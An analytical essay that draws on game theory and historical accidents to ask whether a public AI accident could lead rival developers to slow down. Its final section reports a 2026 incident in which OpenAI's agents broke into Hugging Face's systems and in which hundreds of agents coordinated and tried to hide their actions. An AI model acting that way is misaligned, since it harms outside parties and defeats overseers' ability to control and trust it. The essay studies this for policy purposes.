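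In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) used software traders instead of people. The traders used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, and repeatedly chose whether to join an attack on a currency in the game that Morris and Shin had analyzed. They started with no knowledge of the payoffs or of each other. Yang ran 1,000 simulations for each version of the game and compared the results with theory and with the human experiments.

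| Change in information | Theory | People | Q-learning traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate private signals | Threshold rises | Threshold falls | Threshold rises |
| Public instead of private information | Several thresholds possible | Threshold falls slightly | Threshold rises, especially when uncertainty is high |

A player takes the risky joint action when their signal is above the threshold, so a higher threshold makes that action less common. Public information also made the algorithms' behaviour vary more between simulations. Like people, the algorithms gave public signals more weight than private ones and sometimes coordinated on irrelevant news.

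For these algorithms, publicity discouraged the joint action that restraint requires. The finding is weak evidence about present AI developers, whose executives know a good deal about the game before they start and cannot play it thousands of times. But it is a reason not to assume that a public signal will affect every kind of decision-maker in the same direction. If companies handed such choices to automated systems, someone would have to test those systems rather than rely on experiments with students.

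### Where the laboratory agrees with the theory

People tend to use cutoffs. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, about 92% of first-time players' strategies fitted a sensible threshold. In Szkup and Trevino's main treatments, so did the behaviour of 93% of players with private signals. As predicted, groups also needed a higher Y before they took the risk when the safe payment rose or success required more participants. This gives some support for expecting developers to show more restraint as the danger rises and less as the temptation grows.

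Making information public also generally changes behaviour in the predicted direction, but the size of the effect varies widely. The effect was small in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, while a loudspeaker announcement in the butcher-and-baker experiment raised cooperation from 10% to 90%. One likely reason is that bakers who learned the price privately did not know whether the butcher knew it, whereas players with private signals in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment knew that everyone else had a signal of the same number. An AI accident should therefore have the largest effect when developers previously knew little about each other's information. It may have less effect on AI laboratories that already share evaluators, staff and published research.

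Common knowledge does not guarantee cooperation. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023) in which players with common knowledge of the payoffs achieved the risky joint outcome only 12% of the time. This result is consistent with theory, since the safe outcome is also an equilibrium, but theory does not predict when cooperation will be rare or common.

The clearest disagreement is over how people reason. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed no more than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the worked example with public evidence, three steps would lower the cutoff only to about 0.35, instead of 0.09. A developer that was already worried would still hold back, but a less worried one might not unless it took the accident as an obvious cue to stop, without working through the steps.

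Global-game theory also does less well when players differ. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that with unequal players its prediction was less accurate than a shortcut that treats every level of participation by others as equally likely. The two predictions agree when players are equal but may differ for a leading laboratory and a smaller rival, in which case the shortcut would be the better guess about what each will do after an accident.

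## What past accidents did between rivals

Experiments cannot reproduce what rival governments or companies stand to lose, but the Cold War and the history of nuclear power provide cases with real stakes, including some accidents that both sides saw and others that one side concealed. The Cuban Missile Crisis was a near-disaster rather than an accident, but it belongs with the public cases because both sides saw it.

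| Event | When rivals knew | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo nuclear test, March 1954 | Within weeks | Pause in testing, 1958; partial test ban, 1963 | Over 4 years; over 9 years |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | As it happened | Hotline, June 1963; partial test ban, August 1963 | 8 months; 9 months |
| US and Soviet naval collisions, 1960s | As they happened | Incidents at Sea agreement, May 1972 | 4 years from the first proposal |
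| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Almost at once | US operators' safety institute, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Within three days | Two conventions, September 1986; world operators' association, 1989 | 5 months; 3 years |
| Kyshtym explosion, September 1957 | In part by 1960; Soviet confirmation in 1989 | No joint response | – |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, April 1979 | Rumours from October 1979; Russian admission in 1992 | Accusations and denials | – |

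Only the public accidents appear to have led to agreements. Most of those agreements required little of the parties, and the response was slowest after the one public accident that bore directly on an arms race.

### Castle Bravo and the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far larger than expected, and its fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban.

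The American government considered halting nuclear tests and rejected the idea within four months. According to the official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on 2 April. Within days, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested to President Eisenhower that they explore an end to hydrogen bomb tests. The National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons* records that the Defense Department opposed a moratorium, and on 23 June Dulles advised against agreeing to one. That November he persuaded the French premier not to propose one at the United Nations.

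The chronology begins on 5 February, before the accident, when a member of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a moratorium on large tests. Bravo therefore strengthened the case for an existing idea, but not enough to change policy. The National Security Archive counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States two weeks later.

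Bravo was about as public as an accident can be, but it mostly revealed a danger to bystanders. It gave neither government much reason to think it could safely fall behind in bomb design, or that its rival was about to stop. In the payoff table's terms, it may have raised the danger level θ a little, but it did not reduce the temptation b.

The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the United States and the Soviet Union better evidence about each other. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Each leader had seen the danger and had seen the other back away from it. Messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications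 link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

It is harder to say how much of the treaty was due to the crisis. The three powers had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and public anxiety about fallout went back to Bravo. They banned only the kinds of test they could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. This fits the models of monitoring better than it fits the idea that a shared fright ends a race, because restraint came where each side could see what the other was doing and where they could still compete in another way.

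The crisis also encouraged competition at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of *Cold War at Sea*, the historian David Winkler attributes the later naval incidents to a Soviet build-up that followed the crisis. Moscow seems to have concluded from the crisis that it needed a stronger navy.

### Collisions at sea

As the Soviet navy grew, its ships and aircraft met American ones more often. Crews shadowed each other's ships, flew low over their decks and sometimes collided with them. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan, and each side knew without an investigation that the other was aware of the collisions.

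Even so, an agreement took years. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Negotiations then moved quickly. The navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, and the two governments signed the agreement at the Moscow summit later that month. It requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching them. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the speed to naval staffs who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

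The collisions explain why both navies wanted rules, but not the timing, because the danger had been obvious to both for years. Better relations under Richard Nixon probably mattered more. It also helped that the rules required little sacrifice. A captain who kept a safe distance gave up a chance to harass the other side, but neither country had to build fewer ships. Neither side was much tempted to break the agreement, and the other crew would immediately see any breach.

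The agreement has lasted well. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, describes a Russian fighter's barrel roll over an American aircraft and the buzzing of a destroyer as "rare hiccups" in 44 years. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* shows that eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recalls that Russian and American delegations marked the fortieth anniversary together, and suggests that the silence around the fiftieth may not be a bad thing.

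This case suggests that a signal between AI developers has to be public among the rivals but not to everyone else. Engineers from two laboratories might agree more easily on rules for handling a dangerous system if their chief executives were not defending the laboratories on television at the same time. They would still need something both sides were willing to give up.

### Operators who share a reputation

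The quickest response by companies came after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and raise standards. An industry account, *our history*, says they were responding to recommendations from the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident. But INPO's chairman, William Lee, told regulators in March 1980 that many in the industry had seen the need for it in April and May 1979, before the commission reported in October.

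Lee's testimony, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status and Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is unusually direct evidence of how an accident changed the beliefs of the people who responded to it. The utilities had assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with the regulations, and they learned that this was wrong. They also learned something about each other, as Lee said: "We now clearly understand our interdependence one with the other."

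INPO started with a budget of $11 million for 1980. Of its first 36 staff, 11 were on loan from utilities, and its president wanted a borrowed employee on every inspection team, so people from one company would see how others ran their plants and take what they learned home. Lee also described plans to give INPO a role in certifying which plants could buy insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident.

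INPO was voluntary, but insurance may have given utilities a strong reason to join. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that American liability law had in effect made the plants insurers of each other, and that a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get cover. The utilities also faced a president who wanted the industry to set and monitor safety standards, and regulators who were tightening their own. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former utility executive, lists 100 cancelled plants after the accident.

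The title of Rees's book on this period, *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the usual explanation for the industry's cooperation. If one operator had another serious accident, the public would lose confidence in all of them. This problem differs from a race because the loss from being left behind, which sets the scale for θ, was close to zero for an electric utility in 1979. Most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. Because a utility had so little to lose by going first, θ was far above 1, and taking care was the better choice whatever the others did. A careless operator could still save money and leave everyone else to bear part of the risk, but inspections and insurance could deal with that.

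States in an arms race are in nearly the opposite position. One state's accident may slightly discredit its rival's programme, but it may also give that rival a chance to get ahead. AI developers are partly in both positions. A disaster at one laboratory could bring regulation, lawsuits and public hostility down on all of them, but they also compete for customers, staff and a lead that some of them think could be decisive. INPO is therefore encouraging evidence for agreements on matters such as security or incident reporting, where being careful puts a company at little disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence on whether developers would agree to stop training larger models.

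Even the nuclear industry cannot count on its shared reputation forever. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining. They may feel less responsible for the reputation of reactors unlike their own. Government pressure can also weaken. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how regulation tightened after the accident and then came under attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s.

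### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 became public against Moscow's wishes. The government said nothing abroad until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April and Sweden asked for an explanation. The fallout made the accident impossible to deny, but the Soviet authorities still controlled most of what people knew about its cause.

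Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. The first, as described in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, requires states to report accidents whose radioactive releases could cross a border and affect another state's safety. It came into force on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties. The second, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires states to list the experts and equipment they could provide, but each state can decide whether to help when asked.

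Both conventions dealt with the Soviet Union's failure to tell its neighbours about the accident, which had angered them. Neither limits what a country may build or how it runs its reactors. Governments could agree on notification fairly easily because they gain little by keeping such an accident secret once fallout has crossed the border. In effect, the notification convention tries to make the next accident public too. An equivalent rule for AI would not stop a race, but it could make an accident more useful to developers looking for a reason to stop together.

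Soviet leaders tried to use Chernobyl to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985. On 14 May 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television, presented it as a warning of what nuclear war would bring, and extended the halt. The United States kept testing, even though it had seen the same accident and the Soviet Union had publicly stopped. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. American officials did not regard a reactor fire as evidence against testing warheads. They may also have thought that stopping would hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet Union, which had recently finished a series of tests.

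Nuclear operators took longer than governments but went further. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in Moscow in May 1989, extended INPO's approach to both sides of the Iron Curtain. Lee, INPO's first chairman, helped to found it. WANO now has more than 120 members, which operate over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Operators in Ohio and Ukraine were not competing with each other, and both had seen that an accident at one could threaten the future of the other's plants. The same accident led to lasting cooperation between operators in rival states and a duty among those states to report accidents, but not to a pause in weapons testing that both sides joined.

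### Kyshtym, a warning that rivals explained away

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The authorities evacuated over 11,000 people from more than 20 villages and gave no official explanation. According to a short history on the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture of what had happened by 1960 but kept it from the public, partly to protect the image of the American nuclear industry.

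The agency's own papers suggest that its picture was less clear than that. The public first heard the story in detail from Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, in *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), an article in *New Scientist*. The CIA knew that something had gone badly wrong at Kyshtym, but twenty-one years after the accident its internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) still rejected the correct explanation, an explosion in a waste store, as "a scientifically incredible event". The memo advised the director not to publish an unclassified account, because Americans were arguing about nuclear waste and the agency could be drawn into the dispute.

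Government scientists made the same mistake. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Soran and Stillman (1982) accepted that the area was contaminated but blamed years of careless operation, including radioactive cooling water and acid smoke. They expressed "complete disagreement" with the claim that a waste accident was the cause. An earlier review in *Science* had argued that engineers knew how much heat such waste produced and could design reliable cooling. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) points out that this argument assumed Soviet managers would keep the cooling system working, which they had not done.

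These mistakes mattered because the United States stored similar waste in underground tanks at Hanford, its own plutonium plant in Washington state. Soviet officials confirmed the accident in 1989. That December, two critics cited it in the Los Angeles Times to argue that the Energy Department was underestimating the risk of an explosion (*Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews*, 1989). At a Senate hearing in July 1990, John Glenn compared Hanford's tanks with Kyshtym's. Lippman's *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (1990) also reported that officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode. Congress passed a law on the tanks that November.

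Of these cases, this one comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The accident had little effect on American policy during the three decades when it was a secret or a disputed rumour, but it became part of the argument for new safety measures within about a year of its confirmation. The comparison falls well short of proving that confirmation made the difference, because Glenn's committee had published a worrying study of Hanford's waste in October 1989 and the end of the Cold War had made it easier to criticise weapons plants. The Energy Department's waste director also visited Kyshtym and came back saying Hanford was "quite different" because its waste was cooler.

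The law also came late. Cash, Meacham and colleagues report in *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue* that six years of study showed one of the suspected explosives had almost entirely broken down during decades of storage. Any serious hazard from it would have existed earlier, when Kyshtym was still a secret.

This history does not show that openness would have slowed the arms race. The American response in 1990 was meant to make American tanks safer, which was worth doing whatever Moscow did. But secrecy removed even that benefit. Rivals with partial evidence filled the gaps with what they already believed about the technology, in this case that a competent operator would not let such an accident happen.

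### Sverdlovsk, a warning that exposed cheating

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, reconstruct how the news spread. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported the outbreak briefly in October 1979 and in more detail early in 1980. American analysts then went back to satellite images from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

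The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* shows that by March 1980 most of the American intelligence community was confident that the plant had caused the outbreak, and saw a high probability that the plant was still part of an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but did not think the evidence showed current production. The United States raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, during the first review conference of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva.

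The Soviet Union answered three days later. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) shows that the Foreign Ministry blamed contaminated meat and accused Washington of trying to cast a shadow on the convention. The Americans wanted to raise the matter before the conference ended, and the Soviets complained that details of an earlier meeting had reached the press within 24 hours. The news was now public, but the two governments had no agreed account of it, and each had reason to think the other was using it to harm its rival.

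Independent experts could not settle the dispute while the city was closed to them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found the American evidence weak and told the Senate in 1989 that the facts supported the Soviet explanation. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team visited the city that June and found that the victims had inhaled the spores. Even then, Meselson and American intelligence disagreed over whether the plant had released less than a gram or several pounds. The smaller amount could have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed.

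Soviet leaders knew privately about the danger after the deadly accident, but they kept the policy and moved the work elsewhere. Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief, said that the head of the KGB had ordered the defence minister to scrap the plant, but that the military relocated the work instead. Wampler and Blanton describe a new complex at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days and a strain three times as lethal. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders were still concealing the programme in the last years of the Cold War.

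The Americans learned less from the accident about the danger of anthrax, which they already understood, than about the Soviet Union's willingness to break an agreement. In the models of trust, this is the worst kind of news because it lowers the probability that the other side is willing to stop. The United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not restart them, so the accident did not revive a two-sided race. But it became one of the Reagan administration's main charges against the Soviet Union. Something similar could happen if an AI accident revealed a training run that a developer had promised not to start. Stronger evidence of the accident would then make a pause less likely, unless the rivals could replace trust with inspections.

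In September 1986, the same month as the Chernobyl conventions, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part while continuing its secret biological weapons programme, which shows why a promise to report accidents is of little use if nobody can check the reports.

### What broader studies can add

Political scientists call sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem "focusing events". In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to explain why some change policy and others don't. His explanation includes media coverage, the damage and deaths, and how widely people feel the effects. He notes in lecture slides that several earthquakes led to policy changes, but only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had as much influence on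 state policy.

A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, also finds that the effects of focusing events vary over time and between policy fields. A 2026 paper, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that misinformation and political polarisation have weakened these effects. If that is right, an accident today may achieve less than the agreements of 1963 or 1986 suggest, particularly if people disagree about its cause from the first day.

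This research is mostly about what happens within a country, where a legislature can impose the same rule on everyone. Birkland (2009) describes the domestic pressure to "do something" after a disaster. Such pressure could lead to a law that restrains all American AI companies, even if none of them changes its beliefs about the others. It could not restrain an American company and a Chinese one in this way, because no legislature governs both. The research is therefore only an indirect guide to how accidents affect rivals in different countries.

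Nobody appears to have counted how often disasters lead to agreements between rivals, or compared them with similar disasters that led to none. The cases here are a poor substitute, because historians pay more attention to events that produced agreements, such as the Chernobyl conventions and the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis, than to accidents that rivals noticed and ignored. There is also no control group to show, for example, whether the Chernobyl conventions would have been signed if the wind had kept the fallout inside the Soviet Union.

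The public accidents also differed from the hidden ones in other ways. Chernobyl was more public than Kyshtym partly because it was bigger, and it happened under a leader who wanted better relations with the West. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effects of a worse accident and a better time to negotiate. The hidden cases are a biased sample, because they include only accidents that eventually came out. If two rivals each hid a frightening accident and quietly slowed down, neither the accidents nor the restraint would be on the list.

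## The 2026 OpenAI accident and the calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and a founder of Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI development should slow down. This is the closest case to a field test of whether an accident can lead rival developers to hold back. Once one executive had spoken, the others agreed within hours, but that was nearly two months after the accident, and their companies have since announced only modest delays.

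### From the break-in to Amodei's essay

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were to blame, and on 21 July it said so publicly. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, published 91 pages of their own.

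Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement cites concern that AI may soon automate AI research and does not mention the accident.

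In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. According to Martin, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed the claim.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of the CEOs' statements on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing for slower development. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

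### Which event was the public signal

Everything in this sequence was public, but the events told developers different things.

| Event | What it added about the danger | What it added about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's admission, 21 July | An advanced system had attacked an outside company | Very little |
| Employees' statement, July | Little new | Senior staff at several rivals wanted the option to slow down |
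| Reports of 26 August | Hundreds of agents had worked together and tried to hide it | OpenAI would let outsiders examine its failure |
| Coxon's warning, September | An insider's opinion | Some of Anthropic's own researchers were alarmed |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | One chief executive's reading of the accident | Anthropic would accept outside evaluators at once and wanted others to slow down too |

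By late July the accident already met some of Lewis's conditions for common knowledge. Every developer knew about it and could assume that the others did. It was much less clear that they would all draw the same conclusion, since a rival could blame OpenAI's carelessness and carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the accident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every leading developer to act as if the accident had happened to it.

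The essay therefore looks like the immediate trigger, with the accident as part of its argument. Musk replied within an hour, which left him little time to reconsider the evidence. Perhaps the other executives already thought a slowdown was desirable and were waiting for someone to say so. Or perhaps they agreed quickly because agreeing committed them to little.

OpenAI made two decisions that the essay cannot have caused, which gives some support to the first explanation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that, days before the essay, OpenAI published a policy statement in which Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, supported international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Altman had also told *Fortune* on 11 September that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do.

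Some simple arithmetic shows why the endorsements may have changed few minds. In the earlier example with a danger level of 0.6 and a temptation of 0.4, a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it starts out one-third sure. A willing rival would certainly endorse the essay, while an unwilling one would endorse it with probability q. After an endorsement, the developer's confidence is

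(1/3) / (1/3 + 2q/3) = 1 / (1 + 2q).

If q is 0.9, confidence rises only from 33% to 36%. It reaches two-thirds only if q is a quarter or less, which would mean that most unwilling rivals would have objected or kept quiet. A company risks very little by publishing a short post on a Saturday, so q was probably high. But it was below 1, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. His dissent makes the endorsements from other companies slightly more informative.

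The employees' statement could make it common knowledge that people at rival companies wanted a way to slow down together. But like the Davos answers, the signatures could not show that any company would hold back if its rivals did.

### Why nearly two months passed

The essay appeared 53 days after OpenAI's admission and 17 days after the August reports. Developers in the models respond to public evidence as soon as they have it, so the 53-day gap needs explaining.

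The accident may have been too hard to interpret at first. Amodei relied on METR's findings when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and he could not have made that case as strongly in July. This would fit Myatt and Wallace's distinction between a signal's accuracy and its clarity. The accident was widely known within days, but people outside OpenAI had no detailed independent account of it until late August.

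Developers' private evidence was also changing. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Each developer would have seen this most clearly in its own work. In Angeletos and colleagues' dynamic model of attacks on a regime, private evidence can similarly build up during a quiet period until a joint move becomes possible.

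Developers also had reason to wait for somebody else to slow down first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, repeats Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Amodei avoided this problem by not offering to stop. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators and left limits on speed to later steps that other companies and governments would have to take part in.

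The timing does not fit well with Morris and Yildiz's theory that a sudden shock does more than a slow build-up. Martin attributes the September alarm partly to the accident and partly to tangible evidence of misuse, such as attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research. He adds that warnings had a cumulative effect as more scientists spoke out and more people used AI themselves, which sounds more like a build-up than a shock. The theory could still fit if the shock is dated to the reports of 26 August, but Coxon's warning came even closer to the essay, and it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered more.

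### Sacks, the White House and China

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, drew a different conclusion from the same accident. According to Berkowitz, he argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

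The theory explains this in two ways. First, the danger level θ is measured in units of the loss from being left behind, so someone who regards falling behind China as a very large loss will see a lower θ in the same accident. Second, Sacks distrusted the people sending the message, with some reason, since developers that want their rivals to slow down may exaggerate their alarm. When he dared the companies to act, he was asking for a signal that would set back a developer planning to race.

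The White House responded with a one-page accord that placed few demands on AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Under the accord, companies should have four levels of safety checks, some carried out by outside evaluators and independent boards. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

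Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown and Zuckerberg had opposed one, yet both their companies signed the accord. A signature therefore gave rivals little evidence of whether a company would slow down. The accord also had no penalties, so it did not reduce the temptation to race.

None of the endorsements on 12 September came from a Chinese developer, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was reacting in the same way. That is an outsider's impression, but Chinese developers had less reason to respond. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate first and to slow down by no more than their lead over China. Chinese developers had no obvious reason to join a slowdown that would keep their rivals ahead, and they could also regard the accident as an American company's mistake.

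In effect, Amodei's plan excuses Chinese developers from the first agreement. In the theory, excusing a developer makes restraint easier for the others only while that developer cannot create the danger alone. His plan deals with this by seeking a global agreement later. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement he had in mind. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

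The two governments agreed on a more modest step during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports plans for a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's remark that the technology must develop under human control. Like the notification convention after Chernobyl, the channel does not limit what either side can build. It could still help both sides learn of the next accident quickly, if they report honestly.

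### What the companies have done since

Product releases showed few signs of slowing in the first months. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of services meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Anthropic said it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. That month, ARC Prize credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the first perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test.

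Both companies have nevertheless taken steps that go beyond statements.

| Company | Step | Who outside the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave METR staff employee-like access in October | METR |
| Anthropic | Postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest | METR, if its access extends to this |
| Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve future ones | METR, if its access extends to this |
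| Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Put off its stock listing | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its top models in September | Nobody named |
| OpenAI | Agreed in November to admit four groups of assessors | The assessors |

The clearest example of one developer following another is the promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without conditions, and Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same. OpenAI's announcement in November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But admitting evaluators does little to weaken a developer's position in the race, much as the rules on naval collisions did not require either superpower to give up ships. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison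 with bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

Anthropic gave up more by delaying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the 14-day wait on 30 November, along with a postponement of at least six weeks that he might extend in January. He said the postponement had helped Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that over 100 more technical staff were moving to safety and security, and that Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

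Parekh also reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six weeks would therefore use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. That is a real sacrifice if rivals keep going, but it is far too small to disprove Tan's prediction that warning shots will fail to slow the race.

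The length of the waiting period is rare evidence of how one developer's restraint depends on its rivals'. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. A developer that thought restraint was best whatever its rivals did would presumably adopt the longer wait alone. One that always preferred to race would want others to wait and would accept 14 days only for appearances. A developer in a coordination problem would wait briefly alone and much longer if everyone else did, which roughly matches Anthropic's position. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a law, because it would punish anyone who broke it. Amodei's support for the law is therefore no better evidence of which problem Anthropic faces than the Davos answers were.

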